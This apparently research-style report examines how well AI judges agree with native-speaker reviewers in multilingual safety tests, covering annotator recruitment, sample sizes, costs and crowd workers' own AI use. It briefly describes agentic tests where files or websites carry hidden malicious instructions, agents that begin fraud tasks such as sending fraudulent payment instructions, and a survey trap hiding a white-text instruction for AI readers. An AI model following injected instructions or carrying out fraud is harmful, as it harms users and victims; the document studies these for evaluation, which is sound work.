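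The same network ran a companion test of AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with Hindi replacing the other test's Cantonese and Malay. The tasks used simulated tools and involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. In some, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or website contained a malicious instruction, or the request was easy to carry out unsafely.

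Two AI judges and the human reviewers read each agent's reasoning, tool use and final output, then decided whether it had passed. The discrepancy rate ranged from 15% to 36% across languages for a large closed model and from 23% to 41% for a smaller open one that officially supported only English. It was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. With 312 results per language, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the exact order of those three means little.

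These rates are higher than in the earlier test, but the models, tasks and languages were different. The organisers had also moved the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet after complaints about the first test. Reviewers could still look up the verdicts, so their assessments were not fully independent. Some of the increase may come from reviewers relying less on the judges.

Several national teams published separate discrepancy rates for the two risks:

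| Language | Fraud, large judge | Fraud, small judge | Leaks, large judge | Leaks, small judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 16% | 20% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 16% | 25% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 44% | 25% | 52% |
| Swahili | 30% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| Mandarin | 34% | 45% | 52% | 65% |

The Mandarin figures are above the overall range, probably because Australia's team counted cases that its reviewers could not classify, which the overall rates exclude. The comparison between English and French is more reliable and shows almost no difference.

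Some of the judges' mistakes were basic. Both judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. In other tasks, when an agent began a harmful job and then paused to ask a question, reviewers failed it for having started, but some judges passed it because it had not finished. One judge labelled a result an outright refusal even after noting that the agent had begun the task.

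Seah and colleagues conclude that AI judges tend to be more lenient than people, but Japan's results show this depends on the task. When users openly asked for something harmful in Japanese, the reviewers passed one agent 44% of the time and a judge passed it 58%. When the harmful instruction was hidden in a file or website, the reviewers passed the same agent 58% of the time and the judge only 29%. Averaging the two task types would hide much of the disagreement. The Persian reviewers, by contrast, disagreed with the large judge on only 4% of the tasks with hidden instructions, so the teams may have applied the pass criteria differently.

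The judges' accuracy also varied with the agent. On the Swahili fraud tasks, the two judges disagreed with reviewers about 20% and 22% of the time for the stronger agent, but 40% and 53% for the weaker one. The weaker agent often stopped halfway or asked for more information, which made its behaviour harder to classify. A developer who validates a judge on one agent should check it again before using it on another.

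To separate the effect of language from that of different behaviour, Canada's team took tasks where reviewers gave an agent the same verdict in Persian as in other languages, and counted how often a judge's verdict changed. The large judge's verdict changed in 5% of cases and the small judge's in 15%. In one task, an agent posed as a salesperson and sent a customer fraudulent payment instructions. Reviewers failed the agent in both English and Telugu, but the small judge failed it in English and passed it in Telugu.

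### Looking for stereotypes in nine countries

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had tried a different design in late 2024, described in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). It asked people from nine Asia-Pacific countries to write their own prompts instead of using translated ones. Fifty-four experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology took part in person, and 308 people from seven countries took part online. Participants made everyday requests to four models in English and their own languages, flagged responses that contained a stereotype, and explained why. Human annotators then accepted or rejected each flag, without an AI judge.

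| | Flagged | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

IMDA takes the higher share in regional languages as a sign that models' safeguards are weaker in those languages. That may be true, but these percentages mainly measure how often an annotator agreed with a participant, since responses that nobody flagged do not count. The annotators also differed, since IMDA-affiliated staff graded the English responses from all nine countries, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. A Singaporean annotator might reject a flag about a Vietnamese or Korean stereotype because they did not recognise the stereotype.

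Some accepted examples show why local readers matter. In one story set in Singapore, the model gave a gambler a Chinese name, a drunk an Indian name and a drug user a Malay name. The text never mentions race, so an AI judge could flag the story only by connecting the names to local stereotypes. In Thailand, a participant gave a false and insulting meaning for an idiom that usually describes someone clever or experienced, and the model repeated that meaning.

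IMDA gave its annotators a written guide and half a day of training that included borderline cases, and people reviewed the annotations afterwards. The in-person results still list 17 responses as disputed, 13 of them in English, which IMDA counted in the total but not as accepted. That number greatly understates how often people disagreed, because annotators rejected another 857 flags. Participants earned points for accepted flags, which gave them a reason to submit doubtful ones.

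Many rejections probably reflect uncertainty about what counts as bias. One participant objected when a model suggested cities in the Indian state of Bihar to a man from Bihar who was looking for a partner. IMDA points out that many Indians look for a partner from their own region, so penalising the response may be unfair. Annotators found it hard to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some would have preferred a scale.

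The challenge did not test any AI judges, but researchers could use its data to do so. They could give a judge the flagged responses without the participants' explanations and see whether it separates the accepted ones from the rejected ones. IMDA plans to use the data to build automated tests. The clearest accepted cases would be the most useful, preferably after a second annotator from the same country had confirmed them.

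### What AI developers recommend

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, drew on both the ten-language test and the Singapore challenge in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. The paper covers tests of whether models help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Forum recommends validating an AI judge separately in each language and cultural context before relying on it. It also advises developers to report results by language and type of harm, along with how much the human raters disagreed, instead of a single overall score.

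For these risks, the brief says reviewers need native fluency, but must also know enough biology or computer security to tell whether a response would help an attacker, and enough about local conditions to tell how serious that help is. The same advice may be more dangerous in a country with few controls on access to biological materials. The brief favours tests that native speakers write from scratch, because translated ones can miss harms that have no English equivalent.

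These recommendations address several weaknesses of the government tests, but they don't set a minimum number of reviewers or a level of agreement that a judge must reach. A developer could follow them with one reviewer per language, as Canada did, and still not know whether the reviewer or the judge was wrong when they disagreed. Even one suitable reviewer may be hard to find, since export controls and the sensitivity of the material limit who can read it. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that national AI safety institutes help by bringing together native-speaking experts and providing secure systems for them to work on.

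## Who the annotators are, how many are needed and what they cost

Native speakers can be hard to find even when the questions are only about snacks and school sports. The published records for BLEnD and PRISM show that researchers largely worked with whoever was available, often people with degrees and good English. A check that relies on these annotators may have too few of them to give a precise result, and it may miss how everyone else in the country lives and speaks. Hiring more people with the same background would improve the precision but wouldn't make the group more representative.

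### Whom the researchers could reach

Myung and colleagues looked for BLEnD's annotators on Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. They could not find annotators there for half of the 16 places (Algeria, Assam, Azerbaijan, Ethiopia, North Korea, Northern Nigeria, South Korea and West Java), so they recruited five people directly for each. In each of the other eight, the five answers to each question came from a pool of 40 to 119 people.

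The size of the pool matters when an annotator doesn't know an answer. The researchers could ask someone else on Prolific, but in a group of five they had nobody left to ask. Annotators in Northern Nigeria said "I don't know" almost twice per question, so a typical answer there probably comes from about three people.

| Place | Annotators | Always lived there | Master's degree or doctorate | Aged 50 or over |
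|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 119 | 76% | 16% | 39% |
| United States | 87 | 55% | 18% | 26% |
| China | 59 | 2% | 54% | 7% |
| Iran | 50 | 8% | 52% | None |
| Indonesia | 40 | 5% | 48% | 8% |
| Ethiopia | 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | None |
| Assam | 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | None |
| West Java | 5 | 4 of 5 | None | None |
| North Korea | 5 | None | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

All 59 annotators for China had spent at least half their lives there, but only one had always lived there. Many were probably students or professionals who had moved abroad. All five Ethiopian annotators were men, and all five Assamese annotators were women. In 12 of the 16 places, no annotator was 60 or over.

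PRISM had similar difficulties on a larger scale. Kirk and colleagues also used Prolific, and looked for fluent English speakers living in the country where they were born. Just over 100,000 Prolific users met these conditions, about 70% of them in the United States or the United Kingdom. All 6,584 of those in Africa lived in South Africa, and Asia outside the Middle East had only 32. PRISM ran 33 country-specific studies, but could not recruit people from countries where Prolific had none.

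PRISM's sample is narrower than its 75 countries of birth suggest. Participants lived in only 38 countries, and none lived in India, China, Indonesia or Nigeria. More than 20 of the 75 birth countries had only one participant, and 47 of the 50 people born in the Middle East came from Israel. About 65% of participants were White, and 59% had a university degree. The task also required a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded anyone who only had a phone.

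Matching a sample to a census helps less than it seems to. PRISM's UK and US samples had about 300 people each, so the quotas for some combinations of age, gender and ethnicity came to less than one person (0.83 for young Black women, for example). For other combinations, no one was available. After the researchers rebalanced the samples, 243 people remained in the UK and 230 in the US, and some groups' shares still differed from the census by up to about seven percentage points.

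### What "native speaker" leaves out

A researcher who knows only that an annotator is a native speaker doesn't know where, when or among whom that person grew up with the language. Three of BLEnD's five North Korean annotators had spent less than half their lives in North Korea. These three may describe daily life as it was when they left, and a model that describes a newer habit would then get no credit.

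Dialect can matter as much as nationality. A reader from Seoul would probably have accepted the South Korean words that BLEnD's North Korean reviewers marked as unnatural. PRISM contains English from dozens of countries but doesn't record which variety each person speaks, so researchers can't use it to test whether an AI judge gives lower scores to South African or Indian English.

Annotator pools also have gaps in region and class. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators for a given place sometimes came from the same locality, and that most of the language experts who helped build BLEnD were academics proficient in English. Four Ethiopians with master's degrees, for example, may know little about what farmers eat or how an older relative expects to be addressed.

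These gaps are unlikely to cancel out. The people who are easiest to hire use the internet, have more education and can usually read instructions in English. They probably also write more of the text that language models learn from, so their answers may be closer to a model's than their neighbours' would be, and a check that relies on them will make an AI judge look better than it is. Hiring 500 graduates instead of five would make the result more precise but not remove this bias.

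Only some tasks need annotators who represent the whole country. One competent reader can spot a misspelt word, and a few people who have organised weddings in Odisha can judge a description of one. Judging whether a joke is insulting takes a much wider group, because the researcher wants to measure people's reactions.

### Disagreement between countries and within them

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, asked 4,309 people from 21 countries to rate how offensive they found social media comments. They grouped the countries into eight regions, with at least 500 participants in each. Each participant rated 40 comments on a five-point scale, and at least three people in each region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

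People agreed only slightly more with others in their region than with outsiders. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 across them. The gap was largest for Sub-Saharan Africa, with 0.14 within the region and 0.10 with others. In the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries), both figures were 0.09. Nationality or region alone would therefore be a poor guide to whether a particular person finds a comment offensive.

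The low figures are partly due to which comments the researchers chose. They selected half the comments because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, and another 40% because they mentioned groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation. Agreement on ordinary comments would probably be higher. All the comments were in English, and most were about topics people argue about on English-language websites, so they may not include the insults that matter most in Egypt or Brazil.

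Davani and colleagues also sorted participants into six groups by their moral values, such as how much weight they gave to loyalty, equality or authority. Agreement was 0.18 within one group, higher than in any region, and 0.07 within another, lower than in any region. So shared values can predict people's reactions better than a shared region can, but not for every group. Some important divisions are missing. The researchers did not analyse caste, for example, because they used only categories that people recognise in many countries.

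When regions disagree on an individual comment, the disagreement may be due to chance, because each region's majority can rest on as few as three people. In one of the paper's examples, about transgender athletes, the majority found the comment offensive in Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but not in the other four regions. This difference may be real. But if exactly half the population of every region found a comment offensive, and three people from each region rated it, the eight regions' majorities would still split four against four 27% of the time. All three of the paper's examples are four-four splits, and a dataset with thousands of contested comments would contain many of these even if the regions did not differ.

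Asking new people from the same regions is the most direct way to tell whether a split between regions is real or an accident of who happened to answer. If the split reappears, the regions probably do differ. The averages over all comments are more reliable than any single example, and they show small but statistically significant differences for most regions.

The kind of question matters too. If two Ethiopians disagree about the date of a public holiday, at least one is wrong and a researcher can look it up, but if they disagree about whether a joke is insulting, the correct finding is that opinions differ. An AI judge that labels the joke harmless with complete confidence has missed that disagreement, even if a slim majority of annotators agrees with the label. Replacing the individual ratings with a majority vote would hide this mistake.

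In one part of *DICES*, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations, and the researchers kept 104 of these raters for their results (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). Because every rater judged every conversation, a researcher can tell a strict rater from a conversation that divides people. That is much harder when each conversation has its own three raters. In a second part, 173 people in the United States and India supplied between 60 and 70 ratings per conversation.

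Even this many raters can't support every comparison. The researchers planned for ten people in each of 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, so a claim about older Asian Americans would rest on about ten people. The newer Community Alignment dataset also has ten or more raters for some prompts, but they chose the response they preferred instead of judging whether responses were safe.

Missing answers can also mislead. In D3CODE, people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. Native English speakers are unlikely to understand English comments less well, so some people elsewhere may have been reluctant to admit that they were unsure. Their guesses would then look like cultural differences in the data.

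### How precise a small check can be

Suppose native speakers review 100 of an AI judge's verdicts and agree with 80. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) ≈ 0.08

or eight percentage points either way, so the true agreement could plausibly be anything from 72% to 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many responses. With 400 it is about four points, and with 1,600 about two.

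Comparing languages takes even more responses. If people agree with the judge 80% of the time in Hindi and 70% in Yoruba, with 100 responses in each, the margin of error for the difference is about 12 points, so the ten-point gap could be chance. A developer who tests 50 languages should also expect two or three of the true figures to fall outside their 95% intervals by chance, so the worst-looking language needs a second test before anyone draws conclusions about it.

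These calculations assume that every judgment is independent, but one person's judgments usually have something in common. A strict annotator will disagree with a lenient AI judge again and again. A version of the formula that reduced Kohli's nine AI judges to 2.2 estimates how many independent judgments a set is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the total number of judgments, *m* is the number from each person, and *r* is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. The table shows three ways to collect 500 judgments, each of a different response, assuming that *r* is 0.05 and that people agree with the AI judge 80% of the time:

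| People | Responses each | Effective number | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 10 | 345 | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 100 | 84 | 8.6 points |

If judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, five people who judge 100 responses each give a less precise result than 100 people who judge one each. Giving those five more responses would hardly help, because their judgments can never be equivalent to more than 5 / 0.05, or 100, independent ones. The figure of 0.05 is only an assumption, and the correlation should be lower for spelling mistakes than for questions of politeness. But in any language where the same five people do all the work, their habits soon limit the precision of the result.

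Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used real ratings to test how many ratings it takes to show that one model is better than another. They drew simulated datasets from D3CODE, DICES and a large collection of social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. They then compared two imaginary models, one that matched the human raters and a worse one made by randomly changing some of the first model's labels (30% in the main results).

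For the toxicity comments, 500 ratings seemed to be enough when the simulation ignored who had rated what. When it kept each batch together with its raters, the number rose to 2,500 for four of the eight measures, including accuracy, and to at least 1,000 for the other four. The researchers tried only a few totals, so the true increase for accuracy could be anywhere from about two to ten times. Whatever the exact increase, a study that ignores repeated raters will make its results seem more certain than they are.

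To correct for this, researchers need to know which ratings came from the same person. Pandita and colleagues point out that few datasets have both many ratings per item and labels that identify each rater. Giving each rater an anonymous ID number costs almost nothing.

### More responses or more raters

With a fixed budget, a researcher can have many responses rated once or fewer responses rated several times. If the aim is to estimate an average score, basic statistics favour more responses. Suppose there are *N* responses with *K* raters each. Leaving aside the problem of repeated raters, the uncertainty in the average is

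variance = *a* / *N* + *b* / (*N* × *K*)

where *a* measures how much the responses differ from one another and *b* how much people differ about the same response. The total number of ratings, *N* × *K*, is fixed by the budget, so the second term stays the same however the researcher divides the work. Only more responses will shrink the first term. If *a* and *b* are both 1 and the budget is 1,000 ratings, rating 1,000 responses once gives a standard error of 0.045, while rating 100 responses ten times gives 0.105.

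*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) measured how often a repeated study would rank the systems under test in the same order. Rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible than spreading the same budget over more items.

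Later results from Pandita and colleagues help explain the conflict. On DICES, measures that compare the full spread of human opinion could detect the worse model with 1,000 ratings concentrated on ten conversations, while comparing only majority votes took 5,000 ratings. On the toxicity comments, one rater per comment was enough for accuracy. Having many raters per item helps most when people disagree and the researcher wants to know how their opinions divide.

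Ten conversations would be a poor check for cultural errors, even if they reliably distinguish two models. An error that appears in 2% of responses has only an 18% chance of turning up at least once in ten responses, compared with 87% in 100. A developer looking for blind spots should start with many different responses and one or two readers for each, then send the doubtful responses to more people.

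How many annotators are needed depends on how divided the population is. If 90% of people would find a response acceptable, a majority of five randomly chosen people will agree with them 99% of the time. If only 60% would, a majority of five will agree with them 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 will do so 85% of the time. Close cases need a much larger panel, or the researcher can report that opinion is split.

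*PainterBench* (2026), a test in which AI models make drawings, has a useful rule for choosing the size of a panel. The researchers wanted the average score from one panel to correlate at 0.75 or more with the average from another panel of the same size. If two individual raters correlate at ρ, this takes

*k* = 3(1 − ρ) / ρ

raters, rounded up. In an earlier dataset of drawings, individual ratings of creativity correlated at 0.39, which gives five raters. Instead of relying on that figure, the researchers based their own number on a pilot with 30 drawings. They allowed for the pilot being too optimistic, and settled on 12.

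The same rule suggests that D3CODE has too few raters per region to rate individual comments reliably. If agreement within a region is about 0.12, and this roughly matches the correlation between two raters, a reliable panel would need 22 people. The average ratings from two panels of three would correlate at only about 0.29.

### What the work costs

PRISM's 1,500 participants took 70 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, which comes to £15,750, or about 23p per rating. Kirk and colleagues give £14,850, which allows 66 minutes each. The £15,750 excludes the platform's fees and the time spent getting ethical approval, building the software and preparing the data.

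A study of this size in each of 50 languages would cost £787,500 in pay alone. Repeating it for a new model every month would cost £9.45 million a year. For most purposes, though, a developer would not need 1,500 people per language. A smaller check might have five people judge each of 400 responses, which would take 100 hours per language at three minutes per judgment.

The table compares these designs with an AI judge that reads the same 400 responses per language once. The assumptions for the AI judge are that each verdict uses 1,500 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge) and that a million tokens cost £5.

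| Design, in 50 languages | One model | Twelve models a year |
|---|---|---|
| A study of PRISM's size in each language | £787,500 | £9,450,000 |
| 400 responses per language, five people each | £45,000 | £540,000 |
| The same responses, one AI judge | £150 | £1,800 |

In this example, a human judgment costs 45p and an AI verdict 0.75p, a 60-fold difference. AI prices vary widely between models, and text in languages such as Amharic often takes more tokens than the same text in English. But even at ten times the price, an AI verdict would cost 7.5p, a sixth of the cost of a human judgment.

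A large AI company can afford the smaller human check, since £540,000 a year is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. Finding the people may be harder. If each person judged 40 responses a month, the check would need 50 people per language every month. BLEnD had five in each of the eight places where it recruited directly. With only five people, each would have to work 20 hours a month, and the result would depend entirely on their judgments.

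Time is another limit. Kirk and colleagues collected their ratings in a month, but preparation and analysis took much longer, and newer models such as Claude 3 and Llama 3 were out by the time they published. They describe the pace of releases as incompatible with careful research on people. An answer key like BLEnD's avoids some of this delay because researchers can use it to test many models, at least until the answers leak. Ratings of a model's responses can't be reused in the same way because a new model writes new responses.

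### Pay and working conditions

Researchers have set pay differently. PRISM used one hourly rate for every country. Davani and colleagues followed local minimum-wage rules and report paying more than the usual market rate for the task. Myung and colleagues paid above Prolific's recommended standard and applied the same standard to the people they recruited directly. Compared with a single rate, local rates cut costs in poorer countries, but paying less there may also make it harder to recruit people who are already scarce on the platforms.

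Annotators can also earn less per hour than the stated rate. PRISM's consent form gave an expected time of 55 to 65 minutes for the two stages, but the average was 70. If everyone received the £9.90 that the cost estimate allows, a person who took the average time earned about £8.50 an hour. People who left a stage unfinished received nothing for it.

Such rules can also affect the answers. BLEnD's instructions warned annotators that researchers could reject their work if they chose "I don't know" too often. The warning discourages people from skipping questions to finish quickly, but it also gives honest annotators a reason to guess, especially if they depend on the income. A wrong guess about a local custom can then enter the answer key as a native speaker's answer. Researchers could remove this pressure by paying annotators for their time, however often they choose "I don't know", and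 could catch careless work with a few questions that have obvious answers.

Volunteers don't have to be paid, but they choose when and what to annotate, which left some of Aya's languages dependent on a handful of people. A developer can't count on volunteers to review a new model in Zulu every month, and people who can afford to work unpaid may be even less typical of their country than Prolific's annotators.

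It is also hard to justify asking people to work for free on products that companies sell. Kirk and colleagues point out that the people whose feedback makes language models more useful don't usually share in the profits and have no power over how companies use it. This is a practical problem as well as a matter of fairness, because a lasting check on AI judges needs the same communities to keep taking part.

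## How AI gets into the human annotation

Even fairly paid native speakers may submit labels that are not their own. An annotator can ask a chatbot for the answer or see the AI judge's verdict before deciding. A model may translate the text that the annotator reads or edit the labels afterwards, as Gemini did with the explanations in *JuICE*. Researchers may also use a model to decide which annotators to trust. These practices tend to make human labels resemble a model's, so an AI judge appears to agree with people more than it does.

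### How often paid annotators use AI

The first estimates of how many crowd workers use AI came within a year of ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, used a language model for a summarising task. Later that year, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at about 30% for another summarising task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. Chatbots are good at summarising, so the share may be lower for other kinds of work.

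In a later survey of about 800 people on Prolific, nearly a third said they had used AI for some of their survey work, according to Stanford's business school. That is the share of people who had ever used AI, not the share of answers that came from it.

In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) paid 250 Americans to answer a short survey about drones and recorded what they copied and pasted. They suspected AI use when someone copied the survey's text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted as many times as there were open questions, or admitted to using AI. On the basic version of the survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific group had only 50 people, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical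 Turk is no longer available*, 2026), but researchers still use datasets collected there.

A Prolific-funded study gives lower figures. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In a trial, the detector had correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. But Sean Westwood, a political scientist who studies AI in surveys, points out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and doesn't let outsiders test the detector. The trial also used surveys that AI had filled in entirely. A person who pastes in one AI-written paragraph may be harder to catch, so the study doesn't necessarily contradict Xu and Malkin's 8%.

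These figures mostly concern written answers, whereas a check on an AI judge often needs only a click. An annotator can ask a chatbot to choose between two responses and click on its choice without pasting anything. Xu and Malkin did not count this kind of use. They included a multiple-choice question that chatbots answer easily, and only 67% of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of the others. Many of the suspected users were probably clicking carelessly on it instead of asking AI. Careless clicks make human labels noisier but don't make them more like a model's.

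Copied labels do, and the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose an AI judge agrees with honest annotators on 70% of responses and with labels copied from a chatbot on 95%. If a share *u* of the labels comes from a chatbot, then

measured agreement = 0.70 × (1 − *u*) + 0.95 × *u*

which is 72% when *u* is 8% and about 78% when it is 30%. In a language with five annotators, a single person who copies every label raises the figure to 75%.

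### What researchers and platforms do about it

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI use. People who worry about the problem were probably more likely to respond, but others may have missed AI use in their own data. Twenty-five of the 44 removed the suspect answers, and six included some without marking them. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using AI to fill in parts of this survey.

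The researchers mostly relied on writing style and unusually fast completion to detect AI use. But speed is a doubtful sign. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than everyone else, with a median of ten minutes compared with six, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Prolific now lets researchers switch on an authenticity check for written answers. Researchers can also add their own safeguards, as Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) did in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*. In their pilot on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though some may have had innocent reasons. For the main study, the researchers blocked pasting, added tests for bots and hid an instruction in white text for any AI reading the page to mention hazelnuts. In that study, 4.7% tried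 to copy or paste, and 1.6% mentioned hazelnuts. A few participants who passed every test still gave identical nonsensical answers.

Asking people not to use AI is easy, but the evidence that it works is mixed. When Xu and Malkin asked this of participants on Prolific, suspected AI users fell from four in 50 to none in 50, which could easily be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk was less successful. At least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

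### Annotators who work in other languages

Xu and Malkin recruited only in the United States, and there seem to be no comparable measurements for people annotating in languages such as Hausa or Bengali. AI use could well be more common among these annotators, because multilingual projects often give instructions in English or ask for explanations in English, as Community Alignment does. Rilla and colleagues list translation as one reason participants use AI. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, six researchers thought AI help was acceptable for non-native speakers, while three warned that AI-written answers are especially harmful in low-resource languages.

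A translation tool is more likely to influence a label when the annotator uses it before judging the response, as the IndicSafe annotators who used Google Translate may have done. An Igbo speaker who reads a response in Igbo, finds it rude and then uses a chatbot to explain why in English has still made an independent judgment.

AI use is also harder to detect in these languages. Someone with an English keyboard may write Amharic in another program and paste it into the survey, which would look suspicious under Xu and Malkin's rules. And a researcher who doesn't read Amharic can't recognise a chatbot's style in it.

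### Labels made after seeing an AI suggestion

Researchers sometimes show annotators a model's labels on purpose, expecting this to save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested the effect of such suggestions. In the main part of the experiment, people read 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 in New York and chose which of 20 themes each one mentioned. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

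| | Working alone | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. The shift in labels was large whether or not the researchers disclosed that the suggestions came from AI. Some of it may be an improvement, since a suggestion can point out a theme the annotator overlooked. But a researcher who used the assisted labels to test GPT-4 would be partly comparing the model with its own suggestions.

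Checking GPT-4 against a second model would not have revealed the problem. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, while neither model scored above 0.47 against people working alone.

Experts can also shift toward a model's labels. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts who labelled the topics in transcripts agreed with a model 43.9% of the time when they worked without it and 71.5% after seeing its suggestions.

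In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The task had right answers, so the researchers could tell when people accepted a mistake. Participants who had to correct each figure they rejected accepted more wrong figures than those who didn't have to. People with favourable views of AI also missed more errors, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Reviewers in the ten-language government test faced similar extra work when they disagreed with the judge.

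AI suggestions can still improve human labels. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave professional translators texts in which a person or an AI system had already marked the translation errors. The translators kept just under half of the AI's marks unchanged. They also marked errors the AI had missed, about twice as many as it had originally marked. In nearly every comparison, the revised marks agreed better with a separate set of human marks than marks translators made from scratch did. This is good evidence of improvement because AI played no part in the separate set.

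But Riley and colleagues also planted false marks on words that none of three earlier annotators had marked. On average, the translators left 12.8% of these in place for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German, and one left 78.8%. The false marks were placed at random, so a plausible mistake by an AI would probably be harder to reject. An AI first draft may therefore be a sensible way to find more errors in a translation, but it is a poor way to test the AI that wrote the draft.

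### When two rounds of human labels disagree

Human annotators can also produce bad labels without using AI, and a model may help find those labels. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, October 2026), by three researchers at Apple, compares people and models as judges of translations across 70 language pairs, such as English to Hindi. A contractor hired annotators with native-level command of the language of the translation. Two people independently marked the errors in each passage, which gave the researchers two complete rounds of labels. A major error counted for 5 points, a minor one for 1 and a punctuation mistake for 0.1.

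For English to Hindi and English to Thai, Krippendorff's alpha between the two rounds was negative or close to zero, so scores from one round were almost useless for predicting scores from the other. For both language pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues conclude that one round probably had problems, and that a model can flag such rounds for investigation.

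This is a useful application of AI. Two careful readers of the same translation should agree at least somewhat, so an alpha near zero strongly suggests that something went wrong, but it doesn't show which round a researcher should examine first. A model can cheaply provide a third set of annotations for comparison in every language. This may often be necessary, because human agreement was below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions, in nearly all of the 70 language pairs. Gemini agreed with people significantly better than they agreed with each other in 25 pairs, and significantly worse in only seven.

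Those 25 results don't show that Gemini is better than a good annotator, because one bad round can produce the same pattern. Suppose Gemini has an alpha of 0.4 with a good round and 0 with a useless one, while the two rounds have an alpha of 0 with each other. Gemini's average agreement with the rounds is then 0.2, higher than their agreement with each other, even if a second good annotator would have reached 0.6 with the good round.

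Almaghout and colleagues do not report a follow-up that showed which Hindi or Thai round was at fault, and Gemini might match one round better for other reasons. On a public test set, models were especially poor at finding the minor errors that people marked. The F1 score for minor errors was 0.33 between two people, but only 0.12 to 0.17 between a person and a model. Gemini could therefore agree more with a hasty annotator who marked only the obvious mistakes in the Hindi than with a careful one who marked many small faults. Annotators who had secretly used a chatbot would also match Gemini unusually well.

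A round also involves several people. Eleven annotated the Hindi translations and three the Thai ones, so the trouble may come from one careless annotator. Discarding the whole round would then throw away good labels.

### What a model removes when it chooses the annotators

In the Egyptian Arabic part of the same study, keeping only the annotators who agreed with the models would have removed the ones who were right. About 60% of the translations that should have been in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Both people and models were instructed to give a translation in the wrong variety a score of zero. The people did so, and their alpha with each other was above 0.90. The models gave these translations high scores because the meaning was accurate, and their alpha with the people was negative.

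In this case, the researcher would have seen a warning sign in the strong agreement between the annotators. But if only one of two annotators had noticed the wrong variety, they would have disagreed with each other, and the models would have agreed with the one who missed the problem. A researcher looking only at the agreement figures could not have distinguished this from the Hindi and Thai results.

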